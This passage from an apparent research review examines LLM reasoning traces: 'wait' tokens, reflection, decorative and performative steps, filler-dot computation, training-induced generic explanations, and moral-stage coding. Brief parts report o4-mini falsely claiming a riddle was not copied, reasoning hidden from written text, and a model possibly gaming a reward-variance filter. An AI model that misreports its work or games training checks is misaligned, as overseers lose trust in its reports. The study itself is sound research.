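Zhu and colleagues also tried to suppress reflection itself instead of the words for it. They averaged the model's internal activity just before it wrote "wait", subtracted the average for similar points where no reflection followed, and used the difference as a "self-reflection" direction. Weakening the activity along this direction made the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to the 500 maths problems 32% shorter and lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 91.2%. On AIME, accuracy fell from 55.8% to 52.9%. Strengthening it raised the two scores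 to 93.5% and 58.2%, while adding "wait" to make the model continue gave 93.1% and 54.5%. Reflection therefore improved this model's accuracy by a few points at most, and adding the word was less effective than strengthening the direction.

### What comes before and after "wait"

Models can also learn to solve problems while almost never using the word "wait". *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 models that had hardly used it before they were trained with reinforcement learning, which here rewarded correct answers. Accuracy on the same 500 maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 models still used "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it wrote the word four times in 2.4 million tokens.

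In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to begin sentences with "Wait," and then trained it with reinforcement learning. By the end, the model had stopped using the word completely, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

In models that do use "wait", its position carries information. Kou and colleagues gave a version of OLMo-3 correct beginnings of solutions and copies with one arithmetic error each. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences after 73.7% of the faulty beginnings and 25.4% of the correct ones. The word is therefore some evidence of an error, but if only one beginning in ten contained an error, about three quarters of the "waits" would still follow correct work.

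The word "wait" also apparently makes the model more likely to reconsider, though it contains no fact about the problem. When Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," after a correct step, the model revised the step 20.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% after "Next,". Before reinforcement learning, the rates were 11.7% and 5.0%. Another language model judged what counted as a revision, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

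"Wait" can serve different purposes. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability the model assigns to its eventual answer as the text grows, and locates the point where that probability jumps. A "wait" before the jump usually extends or redirects the reasoning, while one after it usually introduces a double-check or a summary. Banning the word removes both kinds, so the overall effect could be small even if the early ones are useful.

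### Stopping at the first answer

The late kind is very common. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of maths problems. They had a language model mark every line that proposed an answer, and treated the text between consecutive proposed answers as a reflection.

More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and improved accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would presumably be more useful.

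A check that usually confirms the first answer can still be worth making. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to stop one of the models, Qwen3-8B, as soon as it gave its first answer. This shortened the reasoning by 29.9% and reduced average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On the easiest set, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the share of wrong answers more than doubled. Some of these errors may come from the detector stopping the model too soon. A second version let the model continue to its third answer on problems where a classifier predicted that reflection would help. This recovered about one percentage point of the lost average accuracy.

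Reflections were more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues took long, correct solutions and made versions that stopped after the first proposed answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained two ordinary language models on each version, using 28 million tokens each time. Models trained on solutions with six proposed answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on solutions with one, even though their training data covered only about half as many problems. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the improvement, and later corrections accounted for the other 0.3.

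It made no clear difference whether the reflections in the training data corrected mistakes or just confirmed right answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated reflections expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. If so, a passage that didn't help the model that wrote it can still help another model learn.

Maths problems have a single right answer, which makes checking easier. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, gave eight models the more open task of inventing or finding trick questions for a psychological test. In one existing question, the total price of a bat and a ball is $1.10, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball, knowing that the bat is a dollar dearer. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. The models had to supply four questions of this type without copying any from the published tests.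 When a question failed, the model critiqued the failure and tried again.

The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. But of the 567 second attempts that failed, 85.36% failed in the same way as before, for example by copying again. This is less bad than it sounds, because a few types of failure were so common that 74.69% would have matched by chance. The figure also excludes second attempts that succeeded.

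Models that tried again without any critique did about as well as models that used their critique in the form of keywords or instructions. Only a written explanation of the failure gave an advantage, of roughly one extra question, and this advantage was not statistically clear for six of the eight models taken separately. Much of the improvement therefore came from having a second try. One model, o4-mini, submitted a riddle about lily pads after falsely writing that the riddle was not part of the published tests. On the second attempt, it submitted the riddle again with the same justification. Both times, it mentioned the rule against copying but did not apply it.

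### Which steps affect the answer

Removal tests work on any step, including steps that appear to contain real calculations. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) slightly alters the numbers in one step, stops the model there, adds "The final result is", and checks whether the answer changes. It calls steps that affect the answer "true thinking" and the others "decorative". It also runs the test with the earlier steps altered, because a step could otherwise look decorative when an earlier one contains the same information.

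According to Quanta Magazine, between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps in the open models examined in one study had minimal effect on the answers to benchmark maths questions, and removing half of them barely reduced performance. Quanta also reports that when researchers in Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University replaced correct written reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task.

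Such tests can go wrong if the text still contains the final answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 models given a finished solution tended to copy its answer instead of following the steps. A tester who damages a step but leaves "so the answer is 30" at the end will conclude that the step did nothing. When the researchers stopped the models partway through their own solutions to school maths problems, accuracy was 14% after the second step and 27% after the third, compared with 56% after the complete solution, which shows that the steps mattered.

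Researchers can also look for a model's answer before it appears in the text by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activity. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared how early the answer could be predicted by such a probe and by a second language model that read only the text so far. If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, the paper calls the text in between "performative".

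DeepSeek-R1's performativity, as the paper measures it, depended on the difficulty of the questions. It was 0.417 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The score on GPQA-Diamond means that the text and the internal activity moved towards the answer at nearly the same rate. The same model can write a long explanation of an answer it already has and, on a harder question, depend on the text to find one. Stock phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" might appear in both texts.

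*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a case in which a model's decision to act or abstain formed late. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe scored only 0.64 to 0.68 during the first three quarters of the reasoning, about the same as a predictor that used text alone. At the end it scored 0.976. The decision seems to have formed during the reasoning, but a high score at the end is weak evidence on its own, since the probe may just be detecting what the model has already written.

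### Dots that help

In 2024, Pfau and colleagues at New York University showed that meaningless text, in this case strings of dots, could work in place of readable reasoning. The dots contain no intermediate results that a person could read. But a model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the internal results. Dots between the question and the answer therefore allow the model to do more computation before it answers.

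*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested this on large open models that had to answer without reasoning in words. One task was "one-fact addition", which presumably combines a recalled fact with a sum. Adding 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters after the question raised DeepSeek's accuracy on this task from 54% to about 72%. On a two-fact version, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy only from 21.1% to 24.1%, while counting to 50 raised the accuracy of another model, Kimi, from 27.3% to 35.6%.

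The gain disappeared when the filler came before the question. This fits the explanation that filler gives a model extra room to compute, because a model processes text from left to right and can't start on a problem it hasn't reached. But numbers or letters in scrambled order helped DeepSeek less than those in the usual order, so extra room to compute probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

When given a few examples and told not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

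These gains depend on the task and the model. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that every type of filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables, none helped it with arithmetic, and only some helped it multiply four-digit numbers. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on the multiplication task was about 90.6%. Fibonacci numbers as filler improved this by 1.5%, but names of animals, fruits or colours lowered it almost to zero. The paper suggests that some fillers change the model's prediction of what kind of text should come next. No filler worked as well as ordinary written reasoning.

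The experiments with dots show that a tester can't dismiss a phrase just because it contains no information about the case, although nobody has shown that "wait" works like a row of dots. In the lender's system, "Wait, let me double-check the file" could lead the model to correct its misreading of applicant 3's debts, while the model could add "The applicant has missed three payments" after its decision is fixed. To find out, the lender would have to ban the first sentence, alter the second, and compare the decisions over many files.

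## How training produces the same reasons for different cases

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns from examples of good answers. Preference training then makes answers that raters like more likely, and reinforcement learning does the same for answers that earn a reward, such as correct solutions to maths problems. Stock phrases can enter or spread at any stage. Some kinds of training make a model repeat itself when it sees the same case again, while others make its explanations of different cases interchangeable.

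### Sentence patterns in the pretraining text

OLMo-7B's training data is public, so Shaib and colleagues could check where the model's grammatical templates came from. They listed the 50,000 most common sequences of six part-of-speech labels in a random sample of 10 billion pretraining tokens. About 75% of the templates in OLMo's output were on the list, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that weren't templates. The paper's abstract gives 76% and 35%, and describes the lower figure as the share for human-written text.

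Random sequences are a lenient comparison, because sequences that recur in one large body of English are likely to be common in another. Templates taken from human writing would have been a stricter test. Still, OLMo's templates were very frequent in the pretraining text, with a median rank of about 338, against 9,651 for the other sequences.

OLMo also learned the templates early, and later training did not overwrite them. At the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, its average perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text) was about 200 for templates and 500 for other sequences.

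A model can also repeat a sentence from its training text with the details changed. Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo the beginnings of passages that occur many times in its pretraining data. It continued 5.3% of them word for word, and 6.4% with at least the same sequence of parts of speech. One passage gave average industrial rents of $5.94 and $5.63 per square foot. OLMo reproduced the sentences but replaced both figures with $13.92. The result looks as specific as set B, but the figures are wrong.

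Grammatical patterns explain set B's fixed opening better than set A's lack of content. Pretraining could plausibly cause the lack of content too. If most refusal letters in the training text mention lending standards and few mention facts about the applicant, a model that predicts text well will assign a high probability to the standard sentence for any applicant. Shaib and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

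### Fewer answers to the same question

Fine-tuning can narrow the range of answers a model gives to a single question. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned the small model Gemma-2-2B on worked solutions to school maths problems. At several points in training, they had it solve each test problem in GSM8K 100 times. They counted the different final answers and sequences of arithmetic operations, and measured how similar the embeddings of the solutions were. On all three measures, variety fell as training continued, and the model came to put most of its probability on a single solution to each problem.

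Accuracy on one attempt kept rising, but the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts soon began to fall. If ρ is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in K attempts is 1 − (1 − ρ)^K. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on each of two problems. After more training, it always solves one and solves the other 10% of the time. Its average chance of solving a problem has risen from 50% to 55% with one attempt but fallen from 94% to 67% with four.

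Averaging the weights of an early and a late version of the model almost completely restored the success rate over many attempts, but reinforcement learning did not. Dang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified problem with several equally good options, two standard reinforcement learning methods end up always choosing the same option when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, one of these methods keeps the good options in their starting proportions, so the model can't become more varied than it was.

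None of this makes explanations generic. The 100 solutions were all to the same problem, and a model that settles on one solution per problem can still give a different solution to each problem, as in set B.

Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured the probability that two answers to the same prompt are the same, Σ p(a)² over all possible answers a. They divided the model's value by the value for the people it was supposed to imitate, so a ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than they do. On survey questions, three of four small models started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and fine-tuning on enough human answers brought all four close to 1. For computer programs, where the researchers measured similarity instead of exact matches, the starting ratios were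 between 0.74 and 1.64. Fine-tuning moved them towards 1 from both sides.

The two studies may differ because Dang and colleagues trained on the same 30,000 examples ten times, which makes a model more likely to memorise particular solutions. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the mismatch in variety must shrink as the model gets closer to the distribution it is learning. The lender's choice of examples therefore matters, because if all its past letters contain set A's sentence, a model that learns from them perfectly will send that sentence to everybody.

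### Raters who prefer familiar text

In preference training, the model learns from people's judgements of its answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar text, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. From it they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, and modelled the helpfulness rating r of an answer y to a prompt x as

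r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, ε is noise, and π_ref is the probability that a base model, which has only been pretrained, gives to the answer. The fitted value of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters gave higher scores to more predictable answers. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so α may partly reflect quality.

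Preference training that maximises such ratings makes probable answers even more probable. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, the best possible result of training is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When answers are equally useful, training therefore raises each one's base probability to the power γ and rescales. Suppose γ is 4 and the base model chooses between two equally useful sentences with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Training increases the 60% to 0.6⁴/(0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴), or about 84%. The effect on the four refusal letters depends on what the sentences say.

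| Sentences the model chooses between | Within-input diversity, in bits | Input dependence, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of the decisive fact | 0.97 → 0.65 | 2 → 2 |
| Set A's sentence (60%) and the decisive fact (40%) | 0.97 → 0.65 | 0.80 → 0.33 |

If both sentences state the decisive fact, training makes the letters for each applicant more uniform, but they still identify the applicant equally well. If the familiar sentence is the same for everybody, training also makes the letters of different applicants more alike. This second effect occurs only if raters think set A's sentence is as useful as the real reason, and a rater who knew the lending rules would probably disagree.

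Prompting can recover some of the variety lost in training, so a model that keeps giving the same answer may still be able to produce others. For example, a model may tell the same joke about coffee every time a user asks for one. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for five jokes with their probabilities instead. In creative writing, this method made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

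Using models as raters may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that a model judge's apparent preference for its own writing is a preference for text it can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that training after pretraining makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which writing it prefers as a judge.

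Researchers differ on which stage of training narrows output most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and a common form of preference training reduced it. Skobelev and colleagues cite a comparison by Karouzos and colleagues in which the largest loss of diversity came from fine-tuning in some model families and from preference training in others.

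Most of this evidence concerns repeated answers to the same prompt. A 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, also cited by Skobelev and colleagues, compared answers across prompts as well. It found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the variety of a model's summaries both within and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference when the model followed general instructions. The drop across prompts may only mean that the model used fewer wordings for each case.

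### When every attempt earns the same reward

Reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning generic while its wording stays varied. Wang and colleagues describe this as template collapse and trace it to cases in which all of a model's attempts earn similar rewards.

Suppose the lender has its model decide each application four times and gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody grades the reasoning. If the model refuses applicant 1 all four times, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, whether or not the reasoning mentioned the missed payments. Training then proceeds as follows:

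1. The training program subtracts the average reward for the case from the reward for each attempt. The difference is the attempt's *advantage*.
2. It adjusts the model so that text with a positive advantage becomes more probable and text with a negative advantage less probable. The average of these adjustments is the *task gradient*.
3. The size of the task gradient is at most √Var(R) × C. Var(R) is the variance of the rewards for the case, and C reflects how sensitive the text's probability is to changes in the model.
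4. The program adds adjustments that ignore the rewards. One, the *KL penalty*, discourages the model from moving away from its starting version. Another, the *entropy bonus*, encourages varied text.
5. If the rewards hardly differ, the task gradient is small and the adjustments from step 4 make up most of the change.

For example, suppose C is 1 and the adjustments from step 4 have a combined size of 0.1 for every case.

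| Rewards | Advantages | √Var(R) | Share of the change that ignores the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | at least 17% |
| 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9 | 0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05 | 0.05 | at least 67% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 100% |

Four failures have the same effect as four successes, so neither very easy nor very hard cases provide a task signal. When Wang and colleagues sorted training cases into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient grew with the variance while the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed about the same.

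Some training methods hide small differences in reward by rescaling them. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, so rewards of 1, 0.9, 1 and 0.9 have the same influence as rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. If the difference of 0.1 was due to chance, the model learns from noise as strongly as it would from a real difference of 1.

A weak task gradient explains why training doesn't keep the reasoning tied to the case, but not why the reasoning becomes generic. To explain that, Wang and colleagues point to the entropy bonus, which can raise within-input diversity more than total variety and so lower input dependence. Suppose the lender's model starts with set B. The bonus rewards it for varying its text about each applicant. If it drifts to set C, total variety stays the same, but input dependence falls from 2 bits to 0. The model could get some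 of the bonus by rewording the same facts instead, but when the rewards are equal, the task doesn't favor keeping those facts.

The KL penalty fits this account less well. It compares the model with its starting version on each case, so if the starting version's reasoning depended on the case, the penalty should help preserve that dependence. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that a model keeps nearly the same input dependence if it stays close enough to its starting version. In their appendix, the run without filtering lost input dependence, while runs that used entropy or KL regularisation as a remedy kept it stable. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the two adjustments erase input dependence. The link between equal rewards and a weak task signal is better supported.

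### Training on high and low reward variance

Wang and colleagues ran their experiments in seven environments: Sokoban, crossing slippery ice, answering maths questions, reaching a target number by arithmetic, answering questions by searching, shopping online and programming. Most runs used Qwen2.5 models, usually the version with 3 billion parameters.

The most direct test sorted Sokoban puzzles into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate copy of the 3-billion-parameter model on each. The variances can be well above 1 because finishing a puzzle earns 10 points.

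| Puzzles used for training | Reward variance | Success | Input-dependence proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 |

The proxy falls monotonically from the highest quarter to the lowest, but success is 0.3 points higher in the lowest quarter than in the third. According to the paper, both measures fall monotonically, but the discrepancy is only one or two of the 512 test puzzles, so it doesn't matter much for the argument. The clear contrast is between the two runs with substantial reward variance and the two with almost none.

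This supports the claim that reward variance affects both success and input dependence. It does not show that the KL penalty and entropy bonus cause the loss, since only the choice of puzzles differed between the runs. The model nearly always does equally well or equally badly on a puzzle with almost no reward variance, so the quarters probably differ in difficulty too. If the proxy is retrieval accuracy, even 0.73 is far above chance, so the reasoning in the worst run still depended heavily on the puzzle.

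In the ice environment, Wang and colleagues changed how often chance overrode the player's moves. More randomness lowered both success and input dependence. Their account predicts this, because luck then creates differences in reward that are unrelated to the reasoning.

Their remedy is to leave low-variance cases out of each update. The program ranks the cases by reward variance and keeps the smallest group that accounts for a set share of the total, usually 90%. If four applications have variances of 0.25, 0.19, 0.01 and 0, the first two account for 98% of the total, so the program trains only on those. On Sokoban, it kept an average of 3.2 puzzles out of 8.

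In the main comparison, filtering raised the 3-billion-parameter model's best success rate on Sokoban by 16.0 points, from 12.9% to 28.9%. The size of that gain is uncertain, because two other comparisons in the paper, with the same model and apparently the same settings, show gains of 10.7 and 8.0 points. Across all the models, training methods and tasks in the main comparison, filtering improved success in 30 of 40 cases, made no difference in 2 and reduced it in 8. Most of the losses were under one point, but GRPO's success rate fell 3.0 points in the ice environment, and 5.0 in a separate comparison.

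Wang and colleagues suggest that filtering works when reward variance differs a lot between cases. In the comparison where GRPO lost 5.0 points, the standard deviation of the variances was a third of their mean, so the filter was discarding cases about as informative as the ones it kept. In two Sokoban runs where filtering helped, the standard deviation was larger than the mean, but three settings are too few to establish a rule.

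Another set of Sokoban runs gives mixed support. Training on the half of the puzzles with the highest reward variance led to 44% success, and training on the lowest half led to 29%. The low-variance run also had much more varied reasoning and lower retrieval accuracy (0.47 versus 0.89), as one would expect from template collapse. But training on all the puzzles led to only 17% success. If low-variance puzzles mainly add harmful noise, training on them alone should not work better than training on them together with the informative puzzles.

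Wang and colleagues list several limitations. Task signal and noise may not separate as cleanly as their equations assume, and reward variance is a poor guide when rewards are rare or noisy. Strong filtering could stop a model from exploring enough, and the share of cases to keep needs tuning for each task. A capable model might also learn to vary its rewards on purpose to get past the filter. All the experiments trained one model at a time, not groups of interacting models.

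It is also unclear how far template collapse affects the models that most people use. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters and was used in a single Sokoban setting, where filtering added 4.6 points. No test of the account on larger models appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### Fine-tuning that removes the reasoning

Training can also remove written reasoning altogether. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. These models normally write their reasoning in a marked block before the answer, but the sample answers used for training had no such block. A company that adapts a reasoning model to its own records would often have no written reasoning to train on either. The lender, for instance, has past applications and letters but no record of anyone's step-by-step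 thinking.

The researchers checked whether each response still contained a complete, non-empty reasoning block. On chemistry questions, the share that did fell to 0% for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. An empty block is the extreme case of boilerplate because it is identical for every input.

This doesn't show that the models could do chemistry without writing anything out. The sample answers contained an explanation followed by the final answer, so the models may have learned to put their working in the explanation instead.

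The results on GSM8K, which was not part of the fine-tuning, suggest that losing the block can lower accuracy. Qwen3-8B still wrote valid reasoning for 60% of the problems and got 98% of those right. Its overall accuracy was 80%, so it must have solved only about 53% of the rest, though some of those may have been harder. The model could clearly still reason in writing but had become less likely to do so.

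When training examples lack reasoning, a developer can include an empty reasoning block or leave the block out, and this choice made a large difference to whether models kept reasoning. Llama-R1-8B stopped writing valid reasoning on chemistry questions after training without blocks, but still wrote valid reasoning 71% of the time after training with empty ones. Qwen3-8B, however, kept more of its reasoning on GSM8K when the blocks were left out. Olmo-3-7B mostly failed by starting its reasoning and not completing it.

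Twist and colleagues also tried keeping the empty block in the examples but excluding it from the calculation of the training error, so that the model wasn't trained to leave its reasoning blank. This preserved much more of the reasoning in most models. However, Qwen3-8B's chemistry accuracy peaked at only 44% to 47% with this method and a close variant, while training on reasoning written by GPT-5-mini raised it to 55%. Training on GPT-5-mini's reasoning also left Olmo-3-7B with valid reasoning on only 22% of GSM8K problems.

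## The same kind of moral reason for different dilemmas

Raters in preference training may well like moral advice that appeals to dignity and universal rights. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that such training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning. Much of their evidence is that models gave the same kind of reason for very different dilemmas, even when the wording varied. They classified the reasons using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development.

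Kohlberg's theory has six stages on three levels. According to a summary in *EMNLP* (2025), the levels cover ages up to 9, 9 to 15, and 15 and over. The Heinz dilemma, a well-known test case, is whether a husband should steal a drug he can't afford to save his wife. The reasons in this table are invented examples.

| Level | Stage | Main concern | A reason about Heinz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1 | Punishment | He shouldn't steal, because he would go to prison. |
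| | 2 | Self-interest | He should steal, because he would be lonely without her. |
| Conventional | 3 | Other people's expectations | He should steal, because a good husband looks after his wife. |
| | 4 | Law and social order | He shouldn't steal, because society depends on people obeying the law. |
| Post-conventional | 5 | Rights and the social contract | He should steal, because property laws exist to serve people and this one would cost a life. |
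| | 6 | Universal principles | He should steal, because a human life always matters more than property. |

The stage depends on the reason someone gives, not on which choice they favor. Someone at stage 1 could also say that Heinz should steal because his wife's family would punish him if he let her die.

### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models the Heinz dilemma, the trolley problem, a lifeboat dilemma, and dilemmas about stolen food, a broken promise and a doctor telling the truth. They asked for a direct answer, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or told the model to respond as a moral philosopher. Three responses to each combination of model, dilemma and prompt make 702, though the paper says only that there were more than 600. A language model judge assigned each response to a stage.

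| Stage | Model responses | Typical human adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 account for 86% of the models' responses. The mean stage ranged only from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and the differences between prompts were not statistically significant. Kasat and colleagues report an intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency, above 0.90 for every model. They conclude that the models' responses to different dilemmas are "logically indistinguishable".

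They then compared the reasons with the actions the models chose. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.61, so the two were broadly aligned. However, some models often gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions that the researchers considered typical of stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B.

Kasat and colleagues call the pattern "moral ventriloquism" and attribute it to alignment training, though they describe this attribution as "a correlational inference, not a proven causal claim". They also acknowledge a possible circularity, because the training rewards language much like Kohlberg's definitions of the highest stages. As a partial control, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that they say has had less moral training and scores at lower stages. But its mean stage of 5.33 is higher than that of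 six other models, including the general-purpose Qwen3-32B at 5.00.

The human comparison is also weak, because nobody gave these six dilemmas to people and had the same judge score their answers. For their human baseline, Kasat and colleagues cite unspecified research on moral development and the Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose whom a self-driving car should save, but choices alone don't reveal a Kohlberg stage.

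### Coding reasons into categories

Assigning stages is a form of *coding*, or sorting texts into categories by content. Like grouping explanations by meaning, it can detect repetition that word counts miss, but the result depends on how broad the categories are. If the coder records only whether the reason for a loan refusal concerns the applicant or the economy, all four explanations in set B get the same code. Separate codes for payment history, employment, debts and address would distinguish all four.

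A code computed from an explanation can't contain more information about the case than the explanation does. If X is the case, Z the explanation and L its code, then:

I(X;L) ≤ I(X;Z)

The explanations therefore depend on the input at least as much as their codes do. For the six dilemmas, this lower bound can't be very informative, because the stage percentages in the table have an entropy of about 1.5 bits, while identifying one of six equally likely dilemmas takes about 2.6 bits. Even if every response used facts found in only one dilemma, the stage labels couldn't fully reflect this. A reader could probably match most responses to their dilemmas easily, since an answer about Heinz is likely to mention the drug or his wife. Kasat and colleagues don't report testing this.

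Models can also behave very differently while giving the same kind of reason. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had four models decide whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system, for example in healthcare. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96.3% of the time and OpenAI's o3 only 48.3%. Yet a judge model coded 92% to 100% of the reasons for inspecting, and at least 99% of the reasons for not inspecting, as weighing expected costs and benefits. Tafveez notes that the coding rules partly caused this, because any comparison of costs and benefits took precedence over other categories and every prompt contained the numbers for one.

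When one code dominates, agreement between coders is also less impressive than it looks. Two people who checked a sample of Tafveez's codes agreed on 92.2% of them, but they would have agreed on about 78% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.922 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.65

As evidence that their coding is reliable, Kasat and colleagues report that three judge models gave similar mean stages (5.42, 5.47 and 5.35). But the judges could have produced similar means while disagreeing about individual responses. The researchers leave a comparison with human coders to future work.

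### What the intraclass correlation measures

Researchers often use an intraclass correlation to check whether several raters score the same subjects consistently. According to the paper's appendix, the models were the subjects and the dilemmas were the raters, and the version was ICC(3,1). With k dilemmas, the formula is:

ICC(3,1) = (MS_models − MS_error) / (MS_models + (k − 1) × MS_error)

MS_models reflects how much the models' average stages differ. MS_error reflects the variation left after subtracting the average differences between models and between dilemmas. A high value therefore means that the differences between models stay about the same from one dilemma to the next. Each model's stage can still change between dilemmas, as an invented example shows.

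| | Dilemma 1 | Dilemma 2 | Dilemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Model Y | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Model Z | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Here the error term is 0 and the correlation is exactly 1, although every model moves up two stages between the first dilemma and the third. The correlation can therefore be perfect even when the stage depends on the dilemma. If all the stages were identical, for example if all three models were at stage 5 on every dilemma, the formula would give 0/0 and the correlation would be undefined.

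This calculation also produces one value for the whole set of models, while the paper reports one for each model. Separate values would need a different set-up, perhaps with the dilemmas as subjects and repeated runs as raters. A high value would then mean that the model's stage depended reliably on the dilemma, which is the opposite of what Kasat and colleagues conclude. One caption also names a different version, ICC(2,1), and describes DeepSeek-V3.1's value as notably low.

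Whichever version they used, the input was a stage number for each response. Correlations between these numbers can't show that the arguments were logically indistinguishable. The narrow range of mean stages is better evidence that the arguments were alike, but only in stage.

The paper's figures for Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions differ from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), also conflict. One caption gives divergences from the human baseline of about 0.20 to 0.76, while another puts every model's above 0.60. The percentages in the stage table give a divergence of 0.36 for all the responses together, or 0.60 after taking the square root, as some software does. The average of the separate models' divergences can be higher than the pooled figure, but this doesn't reconcile the two captions.

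The stage table is inconsistent with other results. It lists 10% of responses at stage 4, but a chart of the individual models shows stage 4 for only two of them, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% overall. The table's percentages also imply a mean stage of 5.12, lower than the reported mean for any dilemma. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but the broad finding still holds because nearly all the responses are at stages 5 and 6 whichever figures are used.

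### Consistent principles and familiar dilemmas

Giving the same kind of reason in several dilemmas may be a sign of consistency. Someone who believes that human life outweighs property should give that reason both for Heinz and for a starving person who steals food. Kasat and colleagues point out that people shift between stages depending on the stakes and how familiar the problem is. But it isn't obvious that a good reasoner should abandon a principle because a problem is unfamiliar.

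In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar considers coherence a virtue of moral reasoning: judgements about relevantly different cases should make sense together. To test for it, his group wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each giving a stronger reason to choose it than the last, and had models compare them with fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose the stronger statements more often. The best models scored 70% to 80%, compared with 10% for a model without post-training. The test measures choices rather than explanations, but it can show whether a principle guides a model's decisions or is only a phrase that accompanies them.

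The six dilemmas may also be too similar. In most of them, a rule conflicts with somebody's welfare, and citing the rule doesn't settle the conflict, so appeals to rights and principles may be as natural here as the e-SNLI workers' templates were for contradictions.

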